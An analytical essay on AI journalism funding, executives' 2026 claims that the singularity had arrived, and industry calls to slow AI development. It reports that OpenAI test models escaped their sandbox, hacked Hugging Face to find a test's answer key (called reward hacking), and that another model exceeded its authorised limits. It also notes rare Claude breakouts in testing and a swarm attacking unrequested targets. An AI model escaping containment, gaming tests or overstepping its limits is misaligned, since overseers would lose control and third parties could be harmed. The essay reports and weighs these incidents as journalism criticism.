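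The topics also fit the accusation poorly. The fellows wrote about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models, and data centres' energy use. These are mostly present harms, the ones that Timnit Gebru and other critics said the extinction warnings were crowding out. The *Examiner* counts nearly any bad news about AI as helpful to effective altruists, a standard that would make almost every investigative reporter look like their ally.

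The *Examiner* applies similar reasoning to The Argument, a centre-left outlet that received $1 million from Open Philanthropy to cover abundance, progress and economic growth. The outlet later published an article in favour of letting people sue AI companies and a favourable review of a book that warns of human extinction. The *Examiner* doesn't show that the grant influenced either piece.

Tani, who was more sympathetic to the fellows, wrote that some of their stories were positive about AI and that others criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. The criticism of Anthropic matters because a donor with ties to that company might be expected to welcome attacks only on OpenAI. But Tani gave no examples. Marius Hobbhahn, who recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, said its reporters had read the research before interviewing him and asked critical questions about its limits. As a donor he is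 hardly neutral, but he was describing his own experience with the reporters.

A proper test would compare fellows with applicants who reached the newsroom interviews but narrowly missed out. Suppose 60 percent of the fellows' stories on AI companies were critical, compared with 45 percent of those by colleagues on the same desks. If 60 percent of the rejected applicants' stories for other employers were also critical, the gap would reflect who applies or whom Tarbell shortlists. If their figure were 45 percent, the training or the placement would be the more likely cause. Neither result would show that a donor had interfered with a story.

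### Company money and safety money

OpenAI's grants and Tarbell's invite the same questions, and the answers differ less than either side's supporters would like.

| Question | OpenAI's grants to newsrooms | Tarbell's fellowships and grants |
|---|---|---|
| What does the money buy? | Mostly AI tools and specialists | Reporters, investigations and shows about AI |
| What does the funder want? | Customers, goodwill and perhaps lighter rules | More attention to AI's risks and closer scrutiny of AI companies |
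| Who picks the recipients? | Often intermediaries, such as the Lenfest Institute | Tarbell, with newsrooms choosing among the fellows |
| Has a funder reportedly asked for changes to a story? | No | No |
| Has a study shown that coverage changed? | No | No |

Tarbell funds reporting more directly than OpenAI does. A newspaper that uses OpenAI's grant to build a search tool for its archive still pays its own AI reporter, whereas a fellow's salary depends on Tarbell. But OpenAI is one of the main subjects of the coverage, while most of Tarbell's donors seldom appear in it. Some newsrooms have both kinds of support, including the *Seattle Times*, a Tarbell partner that also received money from OpenAI and Microsoft to employ an AI specialist.

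German journalists feared that Google's money would lead to self-censorship, and Tarbell's could too. A fellow might drop a story about Coefficient Giving's political influence, or about a safety group that exaggerated its findings, in the hope that Tarbell will fund a second year. Editors may also have a reason to avoid such stories, because a newsroom that is cutting jobs will find it hard to turn down a free reporter. NBC announced large layoffs in October 2025, a month after its fellow arrived.

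Tarbell is somewhat better than OpenAI at disclosure. It names everyone who gives more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to tell readers about its support, although the NBC case shows that they don't always do so in time. OpenAI hasn't said how much it pays Axios. Tani concluded that editors "may want to think twice" before accepting reporters paid by an outside body with a point of view. That advice applies just as well to money from OpenAI, which bought a talk show the following April.

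### Ten million dollars for newsrooms

Tarbell has since become a much larger funder. In its 2025 appeal, it planned to spend $500,000 testing grants to whole newsrooms. In October 2026, Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that Tarbell would give away $10 million by the end of 2027.

The largest grant so far, $480,000, goes to *Machine Gods*, a video show made in partnership with the American public broadcaster NPR. Its hosts are Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, who covered both the extinction statement and *AI 2027* for the *New York Times*. The grant exceeds the roughly $400,000 Tarbell had committed in grants over the previous four years, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Roose said that Newton had worked with Tarbell before, through his newsletter Platformer, and that Tarbell had not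 interfered in editorial decisions.

*Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the subjects Tarbell wants covered, including the leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, China, jobs, and AI's "transformative potential". Recipients keep full control of what they publish, but an editor who wants a grant will naturally propose something on the list. Abu-Fadel describes the political part of the list as the influence of AI companies and the groups aligned with them. Foundations that fund AI safety work also try to influence policy, but she doesn't mention them among the priorities.

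The other new grant will test how much that omission matters, because it will give NPR's "Power and Influence" desk $250,000 to report on how AI intersects with politics, money and power, a subject that includes Coefficient Giving.

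## The executives who said in 2026 that the singularity had arrived

In July 2026 Sam Altman said on a podcast for entrepreneurs, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and news bulletins around the world reported it. Elon Musk had posted nearly the same words three days earlier. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience of officials and financiers in Bangkok that the singularity had begun.

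I. J. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil had all placed the singularity in the future, where nobody could check it. Readers can check a claim that it has already happened only if the speaker explains what happened.

### Six statements in sixteen months

| Date | Speaker | Words | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | Altman, on his blog | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | Vinge's image, with a weak form of Good's loop |
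| January 2026 | Musk, on X | "2026 is the year of Singularity" | None given |
| May 2026 | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | "in the foothills of the singularity" | None given, and not yet arrived |
| 22 July 2026 | Musk, on X | "We are in the Singularity" | None given |
| 25 July 2026 | Altman, on a podcast | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Kurzweil's curve, loosely |
| October 2026 | Clark, in a lecture | "The singularity is here" | Good's loop, with people still in it |

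Musk's January wording comes from Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reproduces his July post with its date, 22 July, three days before the release of the podcast on which Altman made his remark. News outlets gave other timings. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* placed the post a few weeks before Altman's remark, while *מאסק ואלטמן*, on the Israeli site Srugim, placed it a few days after. Srugim quotes a longer version, in which Musk adds that AI is already superhuman in many fields, so he may have posted twice.

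Musk's comment came before Altman's, but some reports had Musk agreeing with Altman, which would have been striking because the two had fought each other in court. Shivam wrote that Musk "endorsed Altman's framing", although his own article includes Musk's earlier post. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk was replying to a post about recent advances in AI. One of those advances was an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which OpenAI had disclosed the day before.

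Accounts differ on where Hassabis used the phrase. Shivam says it was after Google's developer conference on 20 May, while others place it on a Stanford University podcast. He may have used it on both occasions. He described the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal, so he was forecasting the singularity. Headlines that listed him with Altman and Musk presented his forecast as a declaration that it had already arrived.

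### From the event horizon to the singularity

Altman was already using the word in January 2025, when he posted a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side." Altman (2025) later wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was past the event horizon and close to building digital superintelligence, though life was "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

Altman was more careful in the rest of the essay than in its opening. He described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said this wasn't the same as an AI system rewriting its own code with no human involved. A week later, Fortune (2025) dropped some of that caution, summarising him as saying that humanity had passed the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Calling the change "gentle" also tells readers in advance how to feel about it. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger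 thezvi thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts, then complained that he was trying to convince people everything would be fine when the default was that it would not.

Altman's podcast remark came with no such qualification. It comes almost 17 minutes into a 70-minute episode called "How to Start a Startup" (Küstür, 2026, *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*). The host, Ti Morse, had asked what drives the heads of big technology companies (The Indian Express, *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*). Altman was explaining why he finds his work exciting, and he named no new result. The episode came out on 25 July, days after the Hugging Face disclosure, and the coverage emphasized that timing, but he may have recorded it earlier.

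Altman's two statements form a sequence if one takes the physics literally. A traveller falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon, after which there is no way back, and later reaches the singularity at the centre. In his essay, Altman placed humanity past the event horizon, and thirteen months later he said it had reached the singularity. He didn't identify anything that had happened in between to justify the change. He told Morse that AI had been advancing along an exponential curve with no single tipping point.

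### Which singularity had arrived?

None of the executives was describing Vinge's singularity, although Altman borrowed its imagery. Vinge thought nobody could see past the horizon, but Altman and Clark both predicted what would come next. Altman's essay forecasts AI with original scientific insights in 2026 and robots doing physical work in 2027, and on the podcast he said the singularity would be "hugely positive". Clark's lecture included a figure for American economic output in 2030.

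Altman's exponential curve with no tipping point fits Kurzweil's version of the singularity best, but an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so Altman can't use it to show that the singularity is happening now. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the same objection in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. He said that wherever people stand on an exponential curve, the way ahead looks impossibly steep and the way behind looks flat, so feeling that they are at a critical point is no evidence that they are. Kurzweil's date doesn't support Altman either, since Kurzweil still says 2045. In August, the founders of the payments company Stripe announced that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January, a date that is hard to justify for the same reason.

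Of these executives, Clark came closest to explaining what he meant. In his lecture, part of the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, he described a loop in which better AI helps researchers make discoveries, and the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, which let people build more capable AI. He said that in 2026 "we've gained convincing evidence that it has now begun", according to Asianet Newsable.

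The loop Clark describes resembles Good's intelligence explosion, except that people still do science, each supervising hundreds or thousands of AI assistants. Scientific instruments and computers have long fed a similar loop, so Clark would need to show that AI has begun to speed it up. His evidence, as Asianet Newsable reports it, was that AI had become much better at hard problems in mathematics, physics and biology.

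By the definition most newspapers use, what Clark told his audience also implied that the singularity had not arrived. The Polish broadcaster TVN24, in *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega*, defined it as the moment when AI begins to outpace people's ability to control it, then reported Clark's view that people still control it.

### What the executives could point to

AI had advanced quickly, and Shivam collects some of the best evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in mathematics. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the longest tasks that a model completes at least half the time, based on how long they take a human expert. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about twelve hours in early 2026.

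The METR figures rose 180-fold in about two years, doubling about every three months. That is very fast, but it fits Kurzweil's kind of exponential curve. Good's loop predicts that the doubling time will shrink as machines take over the design work, but two measurements give only an average, which can't show whether it is shrinking. Even if it were, the cause might be companies spending far more on chips.

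The gaps between new models did get shorter. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next frontier model, then 73 to the one after that. Each gap was about two fifths of the one before. If that had continued, the company would have released infinitely many models by the end of March 2026, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Instead the gap settled at around 60 days. Forbes, whose analysis Shivam draws on, also warns that a faster schedule doesn't necessarily mean larger gains, because version numbers are partly a marketing decision.

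Anthropic's figures about its own research bear most directly on Good's meaning. The company says Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company merges into its products. In an internal test, its Mythos Preview model made training code about 52 times faster on average, compared with about four times for a skilled person. In a safety research project, Claude agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week.

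These are a company's reports about its own product. Even if they are all correct, none of the figures measures Yudkowsky's condition for an explosion, which was that each improvement must set off more than one further improvement of similar size. The share of code a model writes doesn't show how much sooner the next model arrives. Training code that engineers have already tuned probably offers much less room for improvement than a test exercise. In the safety project, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents had a score to raise, whereas much of research consists of working out what to measure. Anthropic itself wrote that its models still lag well behind in choosing their own goals, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

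### What reporters did with one sentence

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus called the July stories "CEO said a thing" journalism, meaning articles whose only news is that a chief executive made a statement. He noted that Musk had been making such claims for years. He also noted that none of the executives had defined "singularity" and that, as far as he knew, only he had asked them to.

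Several outlets fit his description. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) opened with the claim, attributed to Altman, that AI had reached a threshold at which it can improve itself. None of the remarks it quotes from him are about self-improvement, so the reporter had supplied Good's meaning. On the same day, the network headlined a video segment *OpenAI CEO on AI surpassing human intelligence* (2026), a different claim that Altman also hadn't made in those remarks. The written story quotes Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and OpenAI, but no independent expert.

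Other newsrooms repeated the story. The Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, in *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*, credited an article in Business Insider. Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*, published in India, had much the same content, including the killer computer in *The Terminator*, and also included no outside expert. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* reported arguments on X and the odds on a betting site. Traders there gave an 11 percent chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year, which depends as much on the company's publicity as on its technology.

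Quiroz-Gutierrez consulted Brian Jackson of the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group and put his doubts in the headline. Even so, the article attributes to Kurzweil the idea of an unmistakable break after which progress becomes impossible to predict. That idea is close to Vinge's, but Kurzweil's curve has no break.

Business Insider went furthest, asking at least five people whether Altman was right. Shivam relays their answers:

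- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that neither he nor, in his view, Altman believed it. A month earlier Altman had said that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028.
- Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity."
- Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement.
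- The economist Ajay Agrawal said that AI systems don't want anything, and that any purpose they display comes from the people who set their objectives.
- James Barrat, who has written about the dangers of AI for years, agreed with Altman.

Russell, Yampolskiy and Bostrom have all warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so they had little reason to downplay the moment. Yampolskiy set a demanding standard when he told Popular Science that in the singularity, machines take over science and engineering, and progress then becomes too fast for people to follow. He already sees a small version of this in his own field, where experts can't keep up with the papers.

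Bostrom answered by comparing the singularity to falling through a black hole's horizon, where everything looks the same to the traveller as it did before. If that is right, ordinary life in 2026 is not evidence against Altman's claim, though it doesn't support the claim either. Physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies, but there is no such equation for AI.

Two Sydney academics, Riemer and Peter (2026), replied at length in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. They point out that a finished model can't learn while it runs, so the one that broke into Hugging Face was identical afterwards. Bostrom makes a similar complaint, comparing today's AI to a brilliant recruit on a permanent first day at work. This is true of the models and would surprise many readers, but it is the weaker of Riemer and Peter's arguments. Good's machine only has to design a better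 successor, not change itself, and a model with fixed internal settings could do that. Their better argument is that people still start every training run and every round of engineering.

Marcus tested the claim against four definitions of the singularity, more than most reporters did. It failed all four, because people can still switch the machines off, they haven't merged with them, they can still see some way ahead, and no AI surpasses the best people at everything. He judged the last definition by ten tasks from a bet, such as writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and by his count current AI could do two at most. Those tasks are a fair test of whether AI has become Good's ultraintelligent machine, but a poor test of whether the self-improvement loop has started, because an AI that writes bad screenplays might still be excellent at designing AI.

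Reports disagreed about the position of Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. In March he said on a podcast that AGI had effectively arrived, and Shivam and Srugim listed him with the other executives. The Week listed him among the sceptics because he had dismissed talk of the singularity and conscious machines as "made up". His statements are compatible, since AGI could arrive without a singularity.

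### An escape or a security failure?

Barrat agreed with Altman because of the Hugging Face break-in, which he took as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". According to OpenAI's first account, the company was testing how well two models could find and exploit software flaws, and had made the models less likely to refuse. The models found a previously unknown flaw in their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answer key. Hugging Face's investigators later counted about 17,600 actions over several days.

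Many outlets described this as an escape. ABC News wrote of a "self-directed" attack, and its subheading said that OpenAI's technology had hacked another company "on its own". The business writer Hoque used the old story of a creation that gets loose in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*. In Entman's terms, the problem is a machine too capable to contain, and the cause is the machine itself. OpenAI said the lesson was that safety "must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities", so it promoted its models' capabilities even while apologizing. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some people accused the company of staging a marketing stunt, but gives no evidence for the charge.

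Riemer and Peter called the attack a "gross failure of security governance" by OpenAI. They object to the phrase "agent going rogue" because it shifts blame from the engineers to the technology. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge professor of communications systems, told Live Science that it was "incompetence on both sides", blaming Hugging Face as well as OpenAI. He said that he and his colleagues had built a system behind double firewalls so that Britain's health service could work safely on confidential data. Marcus called the attack a drill that a human at OpenAI had launched, and said that a physical firewall would have prevented it. In this account, the attack happened because a company skipped ordinary precautions, and the remedy is better firewalls and consequences for firms that don't build them.

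The talk of escape needn't excuse anyone, though. English and American courts generally hold the keeper of an escaped tiger responsible for what it does, however careful the keeper was, because keeping a tiger is dangerous. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could be more responsible if its machine really is that dangerous. Leaving OpenAI out of the story does excuse it, as in a headline that says the technology acted on its own.

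Blaming security alone leaves out the model's ability to find the flaw in the sandbox. A weaker model would have stayed inside. Crowcroft dismissed the attack as amateurish automation, which is hard to reconcile with the discovery of an unknown flaw. According to Hoque, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had broken out in a similar way. Three cases are very few, but they mean that carelessness at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation.

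Neither account supports Barrat's conclusion. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, told Fortune that the models were reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. They were still pursuing the objective that people had set them. Jackson added that a real singularity would involve AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, and OpenAI was still able to shut these models down. A machine can still do a lot of damage while pursuing a goal that someone gave it.

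### One announcement, two remedies

Altman and Clark made almost the same announcement but drew opposite conclusions. On the podcast, Altman described a choice between "AI authoritarianism or liberty". He called other companies' visions of the future terrifying and said that societies that trade liberty for safety lose in the long run. He proposed giving people access to AI, which is also what OpenAI sells. Clark told officials that they had a "small number of years" to act, and asked for stronger safety testing, transparency and oversight. By then, Anthropic was taking part in a wider debate about slowing AI development.

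Because "singularity" has no settled meaning, the word mainly added urgency to what each executive's company already wanted. With a settled definition, one of the executives might have had to explain why his remedy followed from it.

Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Mint noted in July that OpenAI planned a listing later in the year, and TVN24 reported that Anthropic expected one in November, at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. In Clark's most extreme scenario, the American economy would grow from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, or roughly 9 percent a year. He admitted that this sounded absurd, but such a forecast could still attract investors, and Asianet Newsable's report of the lecture ends with the latest prices of two technology funds. The timing gives both men a motive to make such claims but doesn't show that they were insincere. A share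 prospectus would be a better guide to what the companies believe than a podcast, because investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus.

By late November, Fortune had adopted the executives' phrase, running a package of articles under the headline *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026). Only the line underneath attributed the idea to "Silicon Valley's leaders". A companion page, *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (Fortune, 2026), presents six people's views on whether AI can be good, whether people should merge with it and whether it will become conscious. Five of the six work for AI companies or advise a technology firm, and Fortune doesn't ask any of them there whether the singularity has arrived.

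## The calls to slow down in 2026 and whom they serve

Three days after Altman's podcast remark, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to help create a way to slow AI down. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an actual slowdown, and the heads of three rival companies said they agreed. Critics replied that the people issuing these warnings stood to become enormously rich from AI.

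### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, a signed statement published on 28 July 2026, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Progress might then speed up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". This is Good's intelligence explosion, presented as a risk and not as something that has begun.

The signatories argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, but they asked Washington to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing the whole field, without specifying the tools. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that some experts suggest a deal like those on nuclear arms, in which each side can check on the other.

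The letter's signatures had risen from 1,171 to 1,324 by the time Willison (2026) wrote about it. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI also endorsed the aim as a company, saying in a statement that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

Some reporters overstated this request. The signatories had avoided asking for the slowdown described in the headline of CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Peter Wildeford, who runs policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had spoken to many of the signatories and "they don't want a pause".

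OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face prompted the coverage a week later. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He then told an investment podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development." He had called the singularity "hugely positive" that month.

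### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second reason was that the models that attacked Hugging Face had worked together as a swarm against targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

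He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He said the idea, which he now favoured, had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. Studying them for those dangers, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

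Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, but only Altman accepted a specific step. In the posts quoted by TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, he promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, and linked it to his company's proposal for a standards body.

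On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the risks, the Associated Press reported. The day before, President Trump had told the UN that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" for AI.

### Who was quoted and who was missing

The employees' letter is by design a statement from inside the industry. Nolan added three outsiders, who all took the danger seriously: Wildeford; Tyler Johnston, whose watchdog group had received one of OpenAI's subpoenas the year before; and David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded a non-profit. She quoted nobody who doubts that AI is about to design its own successors, and no union official or neighbour of a data centre.

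Coverage of Amodei's essay had the same gap. TheWrap reported that "some critics", whom it didn't name, thought his rules would protect Anthropic and hold back smaller competitors. In Entman's terms, that is one contrary fact rather than a rival frame. The rival frame appeared mostly in commentary, where writers argue in their own names.

In a June essay, Amodei called opposition to data centres "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). This explanation gives little weight to objections to the data centres themselves, such as their noise or water use.

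### The argument from self-interest

The critics' case is easiest to test as a chain of claims:

1. When a company says it is building something of vast power, investors value it more highly.
2. When its leaders warn about that power, governments and journalists treat them as the natural advisers.
3. The rules that these advisers help to write favour their own companies.

The critics conclude that the warnings serve the people who issue them.

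O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes this argument most fully in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025). He thinks that executives who warn of catastrophe cast themselves as "reluctant guardians", and that this role requires huge investment, little regulation and concentrated power. Talk of inevitability also helps them, because people who accept that AGI is coming stop asking whether anyone should build it.

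O'Sullivan's own history of the idea complicates the charge. He traces the idea through Good, Yudkowsky's institute, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book and the effective altruists who funded research on it. Most of these people had no AI product to sell. The companies didn't invent the story to raise money, though they may have found it useful.

In *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, Merchant (2026) contrasts Trump, who presents AI as a source of American power that must not be restrained, with executives who say it may kill everyone. Merchant thinks the executives' story is winning and leaves Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". He recalls that the computer scientist John McCarthy admitted inventing the term "artificial intelligence" when he needed money for a summer study in 1956. The anecdote shows that a name can help raise funds, but not that the field was a sham, since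 McCarthy went on to do the research.

*Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) repeats the distraction argument from 2023 and adds that the executives spoke up just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. But the Hugging Face attack in July explains the timing at least as well, and so does the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who quit in protest days before Amodei's essay.

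### Do warnings make a company more valuable?

Investors seem to be betting on very large future growth. Estimates put Anthropic's value at up to $2 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so a $2 trillion valuation would be about thirty times its annualized revenue. O'Sullivan argues that investors care less about ordinary measures of a business once they believe it is building humanity's last invention.

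Revenue growth is a more ordinary explanation for some of that price. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. A business growing that fast will attract investors whatever its chief executive says about existential risk.

The bigger problem is that the critics treat a claim of power and a warning of danger as the same thing. A claim of power suggests future sales, whereas a warning suggests lawsuits, regulation and products that the company may have to withdraw. A company can make the claim without the warning, and many do. For the critics to be right, adding the warning would have to raise the company's value more than the claim alone does, and none of them offers evidence that it does. Lennard notes that AI shares had fallen during "the latest doom cycle". This is weak evidence against her suspicion, since share prices fall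 for many reasons. She answers that the same people will probably profit from both AI and investment in AI safety.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's share prospectus, the document that describes a company to possible investors, became public on 26 October. In *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), Semafor had written that "We might cause the end of civilization" would be "a doozy of a risk factor" and wondered how the lawyers would handle it.

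Lawyers put the warning about existential risk in Anthropic's S-1 prospectus. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse it or let it act with great autonomy. Anthropic acknowledged that people within the company share this concern, and warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe. Another passage in the prospectus, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, is milder and refers to risks "to society if not developed and deployed responsibly". That condition implies that careless development causes the risk and responsible development prevents it, which suits a company that markets itself as the responsible developer.

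Journalists emphasized the length of Anthropic's risk section. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counted 93 pages of risks, compared with 38 for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. But her chart also shows 50,400 words for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and is not known to pose a threat to humanity. The finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News for *Anthropic’s IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common when companies go public.

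The website The State of AI argues that these warnings carry more weight than Anthropic's earlier ones because the company is legally liable to investors. But shareholders can sue over a risk the company left out, and would struggle to sue over one it disclosed that never happened, so cautious lawyers will include even a remote danger. The passage therefore shows only that Anthropic considers catastrophe possible enough to mention.

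Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, makes the opposite complaint. He thinks AI could well kill everyone, and he says the prospectus mentions this only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot" to make Anthropic sound as much as possible like a normal company. His reading is a problem for the critics, because if talk of extinction raised the share price, Anthropic would have reason to emphasize it in a document written to sell shares.

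He also found something that helps them. He reads Anthropic's main business plan as recursive self-improvement, and the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that this process must go ahead "very carefully, if at all". Investors who put the two statements together would learn that Anthropic's business depends on something its chief executive thinks perhaps nobody should do. David Hsu of the Wharton business school told CBS News that the company was asking people to fund a race while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety".

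### Do warnings bring influence?

The critics' best example is the Security Council invitation, which led two men who sell AI to explain its dangers to the body responsible for international peace. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* read the prospectus as also suggesting that Anthropic was best placed to deal with the risks. Quartz had described an essay that Amodei published in January as "a positioning statement".

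Still, governments would probably consult the heads of the largest AI companies whatever they said, since they control the systems and know most about them. Amodei's warnings also did not give him influence with his own government. In February Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon later labelled the company a national security risk. The dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, not extinction, but it shows that a company can lose customers because of a reputation for caution.

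Amodei's evaluators would also reduce his control over the story, because they could report incidents that Anthropic might prefer to keep quiet. How freely they did so would depend largely on who hired them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that each leading developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. An evaluator that a company chooses and pays has a reason to keep that company happy, as an accountant does. The Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik thinks the regulation that the big AI companies have proposed would amount to self-regulation.

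### Would the rules favour the companies that ask for them?

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators serve the firms they are meant to restrain. It can happen without corruption. If safety testing cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1 percent of its revenue on it, at its recent rate of sales. A company with sales of $200 million would spend a quarter of its revenue, which could ruin it.

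Anthropic's framework would probably spare most small companies, because its requirements apply only to frontier developers, the companies building the most advanced models. Well-funded challengers would have more to fear. So would developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they can't recall a model once they release it. In July, supporters of open-weight models published an open letter defending them, and Willison noticed that Anthropic hadn't signed it. Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban, but Amodei did want a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a cheap model on an expensive one's answers. Such a crackdown would certainly protect Anthropic's product and might also improve safety.

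The step that most deserves suspicion is the agreement among companies. Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, and Amodei concedes that some of what he wants is "legally challenging" and needs government support. The design of the limit would decide who gains:

- If nobody may improve a model faster than a set rate, the companies in front stay in front.
- If nobody may build a model above a set level of ability, the leaders have to wait while everyone else catches up.

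Amodei writes of limits on the rate and also promises that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He may have written this to reassure people whose agreement he needs, but it closely matches what the critics accuse him of wanting.

But the restrictions that the American government imposed in 2026 hit the leading companies first. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks because of export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The companies had not written those rules, but a company that asks for government power over dangerous models can't be sure that officials won't use it on that company's own models.

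### Pauses, a shelved model and open disagreement

Some of the companies' actions cost them money. OpenAI paused training in the summer. In September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. If the company had only been pretending to be afraid, it would have released the model while continuing to issue warnings.

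Writing before these events, O'Sullivan dismissed such efforts as "elaborate safety theatre". His best evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to fire Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while the directors who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that companies drop their principles when these threaten the business. The episode does show how weak that board was, but it provides less evidence about safety, since by his own account the directors' complaint was about honesty.

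OpenAI probably also had a selfish reason to hold the model back, since releasing a model that exceeds its instructions invites lawsuits. But OpenAI would have had this reason only if it expected the model to cause real damage, in which case its warnings had some substance.

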